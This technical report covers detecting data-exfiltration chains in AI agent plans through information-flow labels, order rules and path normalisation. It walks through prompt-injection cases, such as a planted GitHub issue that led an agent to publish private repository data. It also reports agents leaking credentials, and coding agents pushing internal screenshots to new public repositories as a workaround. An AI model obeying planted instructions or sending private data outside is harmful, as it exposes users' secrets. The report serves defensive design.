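# Checking an AI agent's whole plan for data exfiltration before any step runs

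## How an agent's permitted actions add up to a data leak

Data exfiltration is the movement of private data out of the system that should hold it. An AI agent can cause it using only permitted actions. For example, it can open a file it may open, save a copy where it may save files, and upload the copy to a host it may upload to. A check that examines each action separately allows all three. One response is to have the agent list every action it plans to take, and to search the whole list for such a sequence before any action runs.

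An agent here is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as file access, a shell or web requests. A tool call, also called an action or a step, is a request to run a tool with particular arguments. A plan is the set of tool calls an agent proposes before running any of them. It can be a list, a graph of dependencies between steps, or a short program. A guard is a component outside the agent that receives the proposal and allows it, blocks it or escalates it, for instance to a person.

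Many agents never produce a plan of this kind. In a common design called ReAct (short for "reason and act"), the model makes one call and reads the result before choosing the next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts this with plan-and-execute, where the model first lists every step and a simpler, possibly cheaper component runs them in order. If something fails, the model plans again. ReAct suits exploratory work. A list written in advance costs less to produce, but an early failure can invalidate the remaining steps.

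The distinction between the two is unclear in practice. According to *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), the component that runs the plan can range from a simple loop over predefined functions to a full ReAct agent that receives one objective and chooses its own tool calls. The ReAct agent's plan contains goals but few tool calls, so a guard has little to check.

The order in which an agent plans and reads also matters for security. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) identifies ReAct's core flaw as mixing planning with untrusted observations, so whatever the agent reads at one step can change what it decides to do at the next. If the model instead turns the user's request into a program before it reads anything, as in the CaMeL system, later content can fill the program's variables but can't add a step. The same paper notes that such designs have so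 far run only in simple settings, with a small set of tools whose side effects the designers know beforehand.

### Plan A and its harmless twin

Suppose an organisation lets its agent read anything under /work, write scratch files under /work/tmp, and upload files to files.example.net, a host outside its own network. Plan A has three steps:

1. Read /work/payroll.csv.
2. Write /work/tmp/summary.txt from the contents of that file.
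3. Upload /work/tmp/summary.txt to files.example.net.

Each step is acceptable on its own. The agent has to open the payroll file to write a payroll summary, and agents often write temporary files. The upload call contains the names of a temporary file and an allowed host, but doesn't show where the file's contents came from.

The payroll file is a source, a place sensitive data comes from. The outside host is a sink, a place where data leaves the protected system. To connect the two, a guard needs labels such as Public or Sensitive. A label marks a file, a value or the agent's context, and passes to every copy of the data. If payroll.csv is labeled Sensitive, summary.txt inherits the label, and the guard can identify step 3 as an upload of Sensitive data to an outside host.

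Plan B runs the same three steps but starts from /work/changelog.md, a public file, so it is harmless. Its upload call is identical to Plan A's. A per-action check decides on each call using only that call's name and arguments, so it has to treat the two uploads alike. Allowing them leaks the payroll data, while blocking them also prevents anyone from publishing the changelog. The check could block the payroll read instead, but then the agent couldn't do legitimate payroll work.

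*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to agents that connect to outside tools, lists "read-exfil chains" and explains that they are hard to detect because every operation appears legitimate and only the pattern of data flow reveals the leak. In practice, permissions often cover more than a single operation. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) notes that users of current agent frameworks approve a whole tool, such as web search, without seeing the addresses and parameters in individual requests.

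A chain like Plan A can have three causes: an outsider planted instructions in something the agent read, the agent made a mistake while faithfully doing its task, or the user or the model itself intended the leak. The steps can look the same in every case, which is a point in favour of checking plans, since the guard doesn't have to work out anyone's motive. But the cause affects whether the guard receives a truthful plan and whether it receives it in time.

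### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains prompt injection, an attack he named. A language model receives its operator's request and outside text, such as a web page, as one sequence of tokens, and it can't reliably weigh instructions by their source. An agent can therefore follow instructions contained in an email or a bug report.

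The best-known demonstration involves the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* defines as an open standard for two-way connections between data sources and AI tools. An MCP server is a program that offers data or tools over this protocol. GitHub, the code-hosting site, provides one that lets an agent work on a user's public and private repositories (project folders).

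In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs published *GitHub MCP Exploited*, which describes an attack on a test account with one public repository, a Pacman game, and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository, and the researchers filed one that contained instructions for the agent. The user then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read them, read data from the private repositories, and opened a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public one, where anybody could see it. The pull request included the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

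Nobody had tampered with the tools, and heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* confirms that the attack used no bug in the server. The agent worked through the user's account, so it had the same access to private data. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The access the user had granted covered reading issues, reading a repository and opening a pull request.

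Invariant sells scanners for what it calls toxic agent flows, and it attacked only its own demo account, so the case shows that the leak is possible but not how often it happens. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* describes a later attack on a newer product, GitHub Agentic Workflows, in which the security firm Noma Labs got the agent to post the contents of a private repository in a public comment. Like Invariant, Noma Labs used an issue on a public repository, and GitHub's guardrails against this kind of attack did not stop it.

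Willison published his post three weeks after Invariant's. It calls the conditions for a leak the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can easily trick it into handing over the data, and the GitHub server combined them in a single package. Willison advises users to avoid the combination altogether. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is a failing grade.

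But the trifecta describes an agent's capabilities, regardless of how it uses them in a particular run. The agent behind Plan B may have all three even though it is only publishing a changelog. A plan check is meant to leave the capabilities in place and refuse only the runs that chain them together. This is more permissive than Willison's advice, but more things have to work correctly for it to be safe.

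Timing is one of those things. When the user in the GitHub case asked about open issues, a truthful plan would have contained only one or two reading steps. The agent added the private read and the pull request only after reading the planted text. If the agent must keep to its original plan, those steps never run. If it may revise the plan, a truthful revision contains the whole chain from private repository to public pull request, and a guard can catch it by checking the revised plan before the agent continues. A guard that checks only the original plan will miss any steps the agent adds later.

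### Leaks without an attacker

The same kind of chain also arises when no one involved intends harm. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when all the servers are trustworthy and no prompt contains an attack. They gave agents access to eight MCP servers, including a file system, a database, a browser and a shell, and planted realistically formatted fake credentials in the files, tables and web pages. They then searched the agents' later tool calls for those strings. A run counted as a leak if the agent read a planted credential in one place and wrote it across a trust boundary, for example from a web page into a local file.

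The benchmark has 147 tasks. Of these, 135 fall into nine families by where the data comes from and where it goes, and 12 are controls that ask for nothing sensitive. Five models each did 723 runs over several versions of the workspace, for a total of 3,615.

Some tasks leave the agent no choice: a user who says "copy everything" to a new folder gets the keys copied too. Li and colleagues therefore report a separate "policy-violating" rate for tasks that asked only for something derived from the data, such as a report or a script, where the agent could have left the credentials out. GPT-5.4 passed credentials on in 51 of 63 runs of the copy-everything kind (81.0%) and in 39 of 288 runs of the other kind (13.5%). The results for all five models, in workspaces that held the realistic credentials:

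| Model | Any credential passed on | Policy-violating rate | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.3% | 13.5% | 78.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 36.4% | 27.1% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.8% | 36.5% | 71.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 45.2% | 41.3% | 92.2% |

The model that completed the most tasks also leaked the most, but the leak rate depended more on the route the data took than on the model. When GPT-5.4 moved content from a browser to local storage, it also copied credentials in 74.4% of runs, compared with 2.6% when it wrote documentation from files. In one run, the user asked it to update a database to match a team directory on a web page. The page displayed access keys, and the agent copied two of them into the database. One explanation the researchers offer is that an agent can leave a column out of a database query but receives the full contents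 of a web page.

Better instructions help some models more than others. Detailed rules with examples cut GPT-5.4's policy-violating rate from 13.9% to 0.3% without visibly reducing task completion. With the same rules, MiniMax-M2.7 still passed on credentials in 26.9% of its runs, down from 50.9%. A general reminder about privacy did not help DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a small pilot, software outside the model blocked writes that contained a planted value. On browser tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share of leaking runs fell from 79.5% to 51.3% over 39 matched pairs.

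Most of the destinations in the study were local files, databases and shell commands, and it did not test email or cloud storage. The results are therefore good evidence for the first two steps of Plan A, where sensitive data ends up in a place that doesn't look sensitive, but much weaker evidence for the upload. The researchers invented the tasks, and each model ran each combination of task and workspace once. The numbers may also be too low, because the detector finds only verbatim copies and misses any secret that an agent paraphrased or encoded.

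*PixelLeak*, published by the security firm Glow in September 2026, reports that developers' coding agents at over 300 organisations uploaded more than 13,000 internal images to public GitHub repositories. The developers had asked for a visual fix and screenshots of it for reviewers. GitHub's image upload worked only in a browser and the agents worked from a command line, so they put the images in a public repository instead. At one manufacturer, the screenshots showed a utility company's billing records. Glow sells security products, and as Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) points out, it has not published how it found and counted the images, or said whether outsiders took any.

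Glow also reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which openly explained that it had created a new public repository and why. A plan check is most likely to catch this sort of leak, because an agent that makes an honest mistake has no reason to hide a step. The step "create a public repository, upload the screenshots" would appear in the plan, where a guard could find it. But somebody must have labelled the screenshots Sensitive, and the plan the guard checks must include the workaround, which agents reached only after other attempts had failed, according to Mynavi News.

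Some accidental leaks would still get past the check. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports on a settings file in which Claude Code stores the commands that a user has approved with "Yes, and don't ask again", including any passwords in them. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of that file, and Claude had co-authored the commit that changed it in 539 of the 1,105 affected repositories. A secret may enter the file in one session and become public in another. The plan for the later session would include an ordinary step that publishes the project folder, but no step that reads a password.

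None of these accidents needed the untrusted content in Willison's trifecta. Private data and a way out were enough.

### A user or model that intends the leak

An employee can ask an agent to send the payroll file to a private account. Someone can also alter the model itself, and *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* studies models altered to send data out through ordinary-looking retrieval requests. In either case, a guard would stop Plan A if the plan were written truthfully. But a plan meant to leak data may omit a file or a host, or misdescribe a step, and a guard that reads only the description will pass it. A plan that an agent writes after reading planted instructions may be misleading in the same way. Against a deliberate leak, a plan check is therefore only as reliable as the mechanism that forces the steps to do what the plan declares.

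## What a plan must declare before a guard can check it

To recognise Plan A as a leak, a guard has to connect the payroll file to an upload two steps later. The names of the tools and their order are not enough. For each step, the guard needs a record of the tool, the paths the step reads, the paths it writes, the hosts it contacts, and the earlier steps whose output it uses. For Plan A, the record looks like this:

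```
[
  {"step": 1, "tool": "read_file",
   "reads": ["/work/payroll.csv"], "writes": [],
   "hosts": [], "uses": []},
  {"step": 2, "tool": "write_file",
   "reads": [], "writes": ["/work/tmp/summary.txt"],
   "hosts": [], "uses": [1]},
  {"step": 3, "tool": "upload_file",
   "reads": ["/work/tmp/summary.txt"], "writes": [],
   "hosts": ["files.example.net"], "uses": []}
]
```

Step 3 reads the path that step 2 writes, so the guard can connect those two steps by comparing paths. Steps 1 and 2 have no path in common. The file's contents pass between them in memory, and only the `uses` field of step 2 records this. Leaving out any field makes a question unanswerable:

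| Field left out | What the guard can no longer tell |
|---|---|
| `tool` | What step 3 does with the file and the host, for example upload the file or check for a newer version |
| `reads` | Whether the plan starts from payroll data (Plan A) or a public changelog (Plan B) |
| `writes` | Where the file that step 3 uploads came from |
| `hosts` | Whether the data leaves the organisation, and where it goes |
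| `uses` | Whether summary.txt contains payroll data or unrelated text |

Some compilers track what each piece of code may read or write so that they can reorder it safely. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) applies this idea to the tools of a simulated office assistant. Each tool has a "footprint", a pattern for the resources it reads and writes, with gaps for the arguments. A tool that changes one calendar event has the footprint `event:{event_id}`, while a tool that searches the calendar reads `event:*`, meaning every event. If an argument has no value yet because an earlier step will produce it, its gap becomes a wildcard. Kovalenko and Redchych wanted to catch wasteful or careless agents rather than leaks, but a leak check needs the same information.

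### Lists, graphs and programs

The simplest plan is a flat list of tool calls, which specifies only their order. In Plan C, the agent reads the payroll file to count its rows and then uploads the unrelated changelog. Plan C is harmless, but Plan A also reads the payroll file and then uploads to the same host. A guard that has only the order of the calls can't tell the leak in Plan A from the harmless upload in Plan C.

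A dependency graph adds the links between steps. In LLMCompiler, for example, the model produces a graph of calls so that independent calls can run at the same time. Kovalenko and Redchych get a graph from an ordinary list by letting an argument refer to an earlier result. For instance, `$1.events[0].id` means the identifier of the first event that call 1 returned. A later call can pick out part of an earlier result but can't compute anything from it, which keeps the plan simple enough for software to analyse without running it. The links are reliable because the software that runs the plan uses the same references to fetch the data.

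The links don't cover text the model writes itself. If the agent read the payroll file in an earlier turn, it can type the salaries into a web request, as in Plan D, and the request will contain no reference to the file.

A program can also branch and loop, for example to email every customer whose invoice is overdue. CodeAct, another agent design, lets the model write ordinary Python, which is the most flexible form of plan. But no analysis can predict everything that arbitrary code will do, so systems that check programs restrict the language. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) allows six kinds of step: fetch a stored result, call a tool, have an isolated model process some text, show something to the user, branch, and loop. Arguments can contain fixed values and references to earlier values, but no arithmetic, text templates or functions. This makes every dependency visible in the plan, but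 even joining two pieces of text takes a separate step.

### CaMeL, a plan written as a program

The main example of a restricted program is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. It never reads the content that the tools return.
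2. A quarantined model reads untrusted content, such as emails, and extracts structured values from it, such as a client's name. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It tags each value with its sources (where it came from) and its readers (who may read it).
4. Before each tool call, a policy inspects the arguments and their tags and allows or denies the call. The policies are Python functions.

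In Plan A, the contents of payroll.csv would have tags listing the file as their source and, for example, the payroll staff as their permitted readers. The summary would inherit both tags. When the program reached the upload step, a policy could block it because files.example.net is not an authorised reader. This works only if the tags are kept when the agent saves the summary to a file and reads it back.

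Planted instructions can still change a value in such a program, like the address an email goes to, and the tags exist to catch this. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models CaMeL in a small formal language, where an address that the quarantined model took from an email keeps its untrusted label. The paper also proves a noninterference theorem, which guarantees that data with one label can't influence results it has no permission to reach. The proof applies to the formal language, not to the CaMeL software.

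Researchers in 2026 mostly treat CaMeL as a design to build on. Its main limit for checking a whole plan is that it applies its policies at each tool call. In Plan A, the agent would already have read the payroll file and written the summary before CaMeL refused the upload. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a plan to disconnect a compromised computer without the approval the policy requires. CaMeL would stop the plan only at the disconnection, after the agent had spent time and money on the analysis. Their system, CaMeLoT, also checks the whole program before it starts.

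Girrens and Wang note that CaMeL's guarantees also depend on people writing a correct and complete policy for each tool. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, add that large organisations would have hundreds of these policies to maintain, and that running two models takes more time and money. They also object that CaMeL trusts the user's request and doesn't block side channels, which reveal secrets indirectly, for instance through how often a program repeats a harmless request. Tallam and Miller work for a security company and support their proposed fixes with internal tests they don't document, but these weaknesses follow from CaMeL's design. SPA also trusts the user's request, so neither system is built to stop an employee who asks the agent to leak data.

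### Who fills in the record

The agent is the easiest source for these fields, because it already writes the plan and can describe any tool. It is also the least reliable. Even an agent working as intended may miss that a tool keeps a log, and one following planted instructions may leave out a host. Fields written by the agent can expose unintentional mistakes, but a guard shouldn't use them to clear a suspicious step.

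The tool's supplier can instead declare what the tool does, once for all plans. According to the project's official blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), MCP has four yes-or-no hints for this, which cover whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is safe to repeat, and whether it reaches outside systems. None of them contains a path or a host. Under the specification, client software must also treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. Plain-language descriptions have the same weakness, and *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) presents a checker that compares them with the tools' code.

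Many tools have no hints. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) sampled the protocol's public list of servers and examined the 195 that ran. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no hints; 72 servers provided hints for every tool and 122 provided none. In a larger census of 98,291 tools on remote servers, Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, found that hints were widely used but too coarse to keep failed or repeated calls from leaving things in a bad state. The two samples cover different sets of servers, so their findings on how common hints are don't necessarily conflict.

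A parser is more trustworthy because it takes the paths and hosts from the call's own arguments. If the guard reads /work/payroll.csv out of a `read_file` call, and exactly that call later runs, the agent has no separate description to falsify. The parser still needs a footprint that specifies which argument is a path and whether the tool reads or writes it. Even with a footprint, parsing fails when the argument is itself a program. Plan E runs a script called build.py, and the guard can't tell from the script's name which files it opens or which hosts it contacts.

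Developers can also run a tool in a test environment and record what changes. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) did this for the 128 functions of a public benchmark with eight simulated services, including a file system and a messaging app. They ran each function from a range of starting states and compared the state before and after. They had previously labeled such changes by hand and found the results error-prone.

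Running the functions didn't show which changes count as destructive, so two people and two language models judged that separately. All four agreed on 38 of the 49 functions that write. They disagreed, for example, on whether overwriting a file deletes data. The method also misses anything the simulator doesn't model. A tool that quietly sends usage data to its maker would look harmless in a simulator with no network.

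In the same study, giving the finished declarations to the eight models as hints did not measurably change any model's behaviour. This is a reason to give declarations to a guard instead of relying on the agent to act on them.

### Giving each file and host one identity

A rule about /work/payroll.csv works only if the guard recognises every other way to write that path. Before it applies any rule, the guard has to convert each path and host to one standard form, a step called normalisation.

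Relative paths are the most common case. The name `payroll.csv` refers to different files depending on the agent's current directory, which an earlier step may have changed. The benchmark that Kovalenko and Redchych studied does not check the current directory when it scores a model, so it misses a wrong change of directory unless a later call reveals it. A guard will also miss such changes unless it tracks the directory from step to step.

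Suppose the guard must also confirm that the agent writes only inside /work/tmp. A text-prefix test checks whether the path starts with those characters. It accepts /work/tmp-shared/summary.txt, which is in a different directory. It also accepts /work/tmp/../payroll.csv, which leads to /work/payroll.csv because the two dots mean "one directory up". A directory-containment test splits the path into its parts and checks whether the file is under /work/tmp. It rejects the first path because `tmp-shared` and `tmp` are different names, and it rejects the second if the guard resolves the dots first.

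*Ground-Side Mission Plan Compilation with Policy-as-Code Guardrails for Cloud-Native Satellite Platforms* (Tsai and Chung, 2026) presents a compiler that uses the containment test. The compiler checks a mission plan written by a person and converts it into files that computers on a satellite can run. AI agents can use it through six MCP tools. To keep the agents away from other files, the compiler tests containment with Python's `relative_to` function and accepts only bare filenames from one approved directory. The filename restriction matters because `relative_to` compares the parts of a path without resolving `..` or looking at the disk. A guard for ordinary agents can't insist on bare filenames, so it has to resolve each path before testing containment.

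MCP's reference file server had this weakness. NVD's *CVE-2025-53110*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that older versions could give access to unintended files if a path's prefix matched an allowed directory. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) describes a related flaw in the same server involving symbolic links (files that point to another location). A link at /work/tmp/notes.txt may lead to /work/payroll.csv, and even a correct containment test will accept the link's own path. The guard has to follow the link to the real file, which requires access to the disk where the agent will run.

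A guard needs to interpret wildcards cautiously. If a step reads /work/*.csv, the guard can list the matching files at the time of the check, or it can treat the step as reading everything the pattern could match. Listing the files is more precise, but it can miss a new file that appears between the check and the step.

The guard also has to compare host names in full, part by part, ignoring case. The end of a host name identifies its owner, so a guard that only checked whether the name starts with files.example.net would accept files.example.net.example.org, which belongs to someone else.

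A correct host name may not identify the recipient. Plan F uploads the payroll summary to an approved storage host without declaring which account receives it, and that account could belong to anyone. In *SecureClaw* (2026), the agent proposes an action, and a trusted gateway outside the agent adds the caller, the session and other relevant facts, such as recipients. The gateway then puts the request into a fixed form and authorises it.

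### Where labels come from

Once each file and host has one identity, a policy can give it a label. A short table is enough for Plans A to C: /work/payroll.csv is Sensitive, /work/changelog.md is Public, and files.example.net may receive only Public data. With thousands of files, an organisation would more likely label whole directories and treat unlabelled files as Sensitive.

In SPA, the organisation running the agent sets two labels for each tool. The first limits how confidential the data it receives can be. The second sets a minimum confidentiality for what it returns, because a database query with harmless arguments can still return salaries. Text that the planning model writes into the plan gets the label of the user's request. SPA also stores each result with its label, so a summary of payroll data is still Sensitive when the agent reuses it a week later. The passwords in Claude Code's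 settings files had no such stored label.

SPA has a second set of labels for how trustworthy data is. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines everyday agent tasks with prompt injections, SPA's label checks reduced successful attacks of one type to zero, but also cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. Girrens and Wang attribute most of this drop to the trust labels, because many legitimate tasks require the agent to act on outside data. Confidentiality labels alone are enough to detect Plan A's leak, so a guard that looks only for leaks should let the agent complete more tasks, though they don't report a figure for that.

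No later check corrects a wrong label. If somebody marks payroll.csv as Public, Plan A will pass.

### Missing fields and unknown tools

An empty field differs from a missing one, because `"hosts": []` declares that the step contacts no hosts, while omitting `hosts` leaves its contacts undeclared. The satellite compiler, for example, has an optional field that describes the landscape in an image. When a plan omits this field, the compiler can't tell whether the author forgot it or didn't need it, so the plan passes every check even if a service depends on the field.

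The compiler treats another optional field more strictly. One of its ten policy rules rejects a plan if a step requires a graphics processor but doesn't name a fallback. A guard can similarly refuse an upload with no host or a file write with no path. Such rules are fast to run; Tsai and Chung measured about 0.1 seconds for all ten on a plan with 1,000 events. However, they are meant to catch honest mistakes, and the compiler isn't designed to defend against a hostile author.

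MCP treats a tool without hints as one that may change things, destroy data and reach outside systems. A leak check needs to be just as cautious, assuming that a step could read any file if `reads` is missing and contact anyone if `hosts` is missing. Plan E could then read private data and send it out in a single step, so the guard should block it or ask a person.

SPA blocks the request if any check fails and doesn't give the planning model a second try, so the model can't keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passes. But more than half of the tools in a random sample have no hints, so blocking every unknown tool would stop a lot of legitimate work. Asking a person each time would tempt many users to choose "Always Allow" again.

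Permissions can reduce the number of unknowns. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, each agent's permissions list the hosts it may reach, and its file tools can't express a path outside its own directories. The system also blocks network access for the standard shell tool, so a guard could treat a missing `hosts` field for that tool as "none".

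## Finding the leak by order of actions and by flow of data

A guard that has a complete record of every step can search the plan for a leak in two ways. An order rule limits which actions may follow which, whatever data they carry. A flow rule limits where data from a source may end up after passing through the steps in between. For the payroll example, the rules are:

- Order rule: no upload to an outside host after a read of a Sensitive file.
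- Flow rule: no upload to an outside host of data derived from a Sensitive file.

### Checking the order of actions

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), gives the classic example of an order rule, "No Send after FileRead", and draws it as a machine with two states. The machine starts in the state "no file read". Any file read moves it to the state "file read", where it accepts every action except a send. The payroll version counts only reads of Sensitive files:

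```
sensitive_read = false
for each step s, in order:
    if s reads a Sensitive file:
        sensitive_read = true
    if s sends data to an outside host and sensitive_read:
        reject the plan
accept the plan
```

The guard rejects a plan if some step i reads a Sensitive file and some step j, with i ≤ j, sends data outside. The case i = j covers a single step that uploads payroll.csv directly. Temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences, can express the same condition.

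The rule needs to store only one yes-or-no value. It ignores the `writes` and `uses` fields, so an agent can't evade it by misstating how data passes between its steps.

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) applies rules of this kind to agents, using Answer Set Programming, a logic language in which a solver works out which calls the rules forbid. One type of rule denies network communication after the agent has accessed sensitive local data, even if each action alone is permitted. Ravindran and Deochake tested 20 scenarios, eight of them with several steps. The logic rules, a version in ordinary Python and a language model with full instructions all classified every scenario correctly. Performance dropped substantially when they removed the rules about combinations and about undeclared behaviour. But they designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect score mainly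 confirms that the rules do what their designers intended.

Schneider's paper also explains why a guard might use such a blunt rule. A monitor that watches an agent's steps observes only one run. Whether information passed from the payroll to an upload depends on what the agent would have uploaded if the payroll had been different, which the monitor can't observe. It therefore can't enforce "no information flow" exactly, so it has to enforce a stricter rule that also blocks some harmless runs. Schneider excludes compilers from this limit because they analyse a program's text and can account for runs that haven't happened. A guard that checks a whole plan before any step runs is in a similar position to a compiler.

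### Passing labels from input to output

The flow rule goes back to Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). In Denning's model, every file and variable has a security class, which corresponds to a label in this report. A flow relation lists which classes may pass information to which others. For example, data may flow from a Public file to a Sensitive one, but not the other way.

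When an operation combines several inputs, the result gets the join of their labels. With only Public and Sensitive, the join is the stricter of the two. Larger organisations may have labels that can't be ranked by strictness. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses sets of permitted readers, where the join keeps only the readers in both sets. If HR and finance may read the payroll, and legal and finance may read the contracts, only finance may read a document made from both. Mathematicians call a system of labels a lattice if every pair has a join and a few further conditions hold.

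A guard can apply this to the plan records from the previous section. In the following algorithm, `limit[h]` is the strictest label that host h may receive, and `<=` means "no stricter than":

```
label[f] = the policy's label, for every file f

for each step s, in order:
    data = Public
    for each file f in s.reads:
        data = join(data, label[f])
    for each earlier step u in s.uses:
        data = join(data, result[u])
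    for each host h in s.hosts:
        if not (data <= limit[h]): reject the plan
    for each file f in s.writes:
        label[f] = data
    result[s] = data
accept the plan
```

Each kind of step affects the labels differently:

- A read gives its result the label of the file.
- A write gives the file the label of the data. If the step appends to a file, the guard must join the new label with the old one, because the old contents are still there.
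- A copy is a read and a write in one step, so the new file gets the old file's label.
- An upload changes no file labels. The guard compares the label of the data with the host's limit and rejects the whole plan if the data is too sensitive.

The guard updates a table of labels as if the steps had run, without running any of them. It can therefore catch a problem in the plan's last step before the first step starts.

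### Plans A to D under both rules

In this table, files.example.net may receive only Public data.

| Step | Order rule: Sensitive read so far? | Flow rule: label of the data |
|---|---|---|
| A1. Read payroll.csv | Yes | Sensitive |
| A2. Write summary.txt | Yes | Sensitive, from step 1 |
| A3. Upload summary.txt | Yes: reject | Sensitive: reject |
| B1. Read changelog.md | No | Public |
| B2. Write summary.txt | No | Public, from step 1 |
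| B3. Upload summary.txt | No: accept | Public: accept |
| C1. Read payroll.csv to count its rows | Yes | Sensitive |
| C2. Upload changelog.md | Yes: reject | Public: accept |
| D1. Read payroll.csv | Yes | Sensitive |
| D2. Send a request whose text the agent composes | Yes: reject | Public: accept |

Both rules separate Plan A from Plan B, which a per-action check can't do. They give different results on the other two plans, and each is wrong once. The order rule rejects Plan C even though the upload has nothing to do with the payroll. This mistake would be common for an agent that works with private files all day, since almost any upload would come after some Sensitive read.

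The flow rule accepts Plan D, which may be a leak. Step D2 reads no file and its `uses` field is empty, so the algorithm keeps the starting label, Public, even if the agent types salaries from memory into the request.

The rules also differ when one plan continues from another. Suppose one session reads payroll data and writes summary.txt, and a later session uploads that file. The guard can save the file's Sensitive label between sessions and reject the upload. An order rule that starts afresh with each plan and uses only the organisation's original labels has no record of the earlier payroll read.

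### Adding a label for the agent's memory

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) distinguishes two ways data can influence a language model's next output. The influence is explicit if pieces of the data appear in the new text, possibly in altered form, and implicit if the data only affects the agent's decision to produce that text. Plan D may involve explicit influence, but the guard can't inspect the model's internals to detect it.

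The cautious solution is a context label, which covers everything the agent has read into its working memory. The context starts as Public and becomes Sensitive when the agent reads the payroll. In the algorithm, every step then starts with `data = context` in place of `data = Public`. Plan D's request becomes Sensitive, and the guard rejects it.

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) illustrates this drawback with a worked example. An agent reads a brief that partners may see, then an internal financial report, and then emails a partner outside the company. The system blocks the email, whatever it contains, because the agent read the report in the same session. Plan C fails for the same reason, because the agent's context was Sensitive when it chose the upload.

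On Plans A to D, the flow rule with a context label gives the same answers as the order rule. Costa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. They write that a guard would essentially have to forbid any tool that may write to a public place after any tool that may read secret data, if it is also to prevent leaks through the agent's choice of actions. They settle for a weaker guarantee called explicit secrecy, which stops an agent from passing the secret data itself to a public place. Someone who sees the sequence of tool calls may still infer something about the data.

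Under a context label, reading one Sensitive file also makes every note the agent writes afterward Sensitive, along with anything made from those notes. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) says the label can quickly become too restrictive, and recommends keeping restricted data out of the planning model's memory.

### Declaring the links between values

FIDES, a system built by Costa and colleagues, does this. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the current context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool, or have an isolated model with no tools process the contents and store the answer in a new variable. Because the planning model never reads the data, the context label stays the same.

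A plan can use the same idea to separate Plans C and D. With variables, Plan C becomes:

1. Read payroll.csv into variable p.
2. Count the rows of p and store the number in n.
3. Upload changelog.md.

Plan D becomes:

1. Read payroll.csv into variable p.
2. Have an isolated model compose the request text from p and store it in t.
3. Send t to files.example.net.

The flow rule rejects Plan D because its `uses` fields connect the payroll to the request, and accepts Plan C because nothing connects the payroll to the upload. If the request in Plan D is unrelated to the payroll, the isolated model can compose it without p, and the guard can allow it.

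This works only if the planning model hasn't read the payroll in some other way. If it has, it can write the salaries into the plan as fixed text. Some tasks also require the planning model to read the data. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete today's tasks from a to-do app. The agent can't choose its tools until it knows the tasks, so the model has to open the variable, which raises the context label.

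On the AgentDojo benchmark, FIDES stopped every attack when it enforced suitable policies. With GPT-4o, it also completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner, and with the reasoning model o1 it completed 16% more. With the policies switched off, its extra machinery reduced task completion by 6.3% relative to the basic planner. Both models are now old, but the results suggest that hiding data from the planner can let an agent complete tasks that a context label would block. FIDES checks calls one at a time as the agent works, so these figures don't measure a whole-plan check.

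Costa and colleagues also describe an approach by Siddiqui and colleagues that leaves the data in the context. It identifies which earlier messages influenced a response, then generates the response again from those messages alone. If the payroll isn't among them, the response doesn't need the payroll's label.

### Longer chains of files

A plan may contain many more steps than Plan A between the source and the sink. For example, an agent might prepare an archive like this:

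1. Read payroll.csv (Sensitive).
2. Write its contents to draft.txt (now Sensitive).
3. Copy draft.txt to final.txt (now Sensitive).
4. Pack final.txt and changelog.md into report.zip (now Sensitive).
5. Upload report.zip to files.example.net (reject).

Suppose a guard instead used the fixed pattern "read a Sensitive file, write its contents to a new file, upload that file." The pattern matches Plan A but not this plan, because the agent writes the payroll data to draft.txt and uploads report.zip. A second pattern with two more steps would match this plan, but it would miss a plan that makes another copy. Label propagation works for any number of copies. The guard makes one more update to the table for each additional file and doesn't have to trace the chain backwards.

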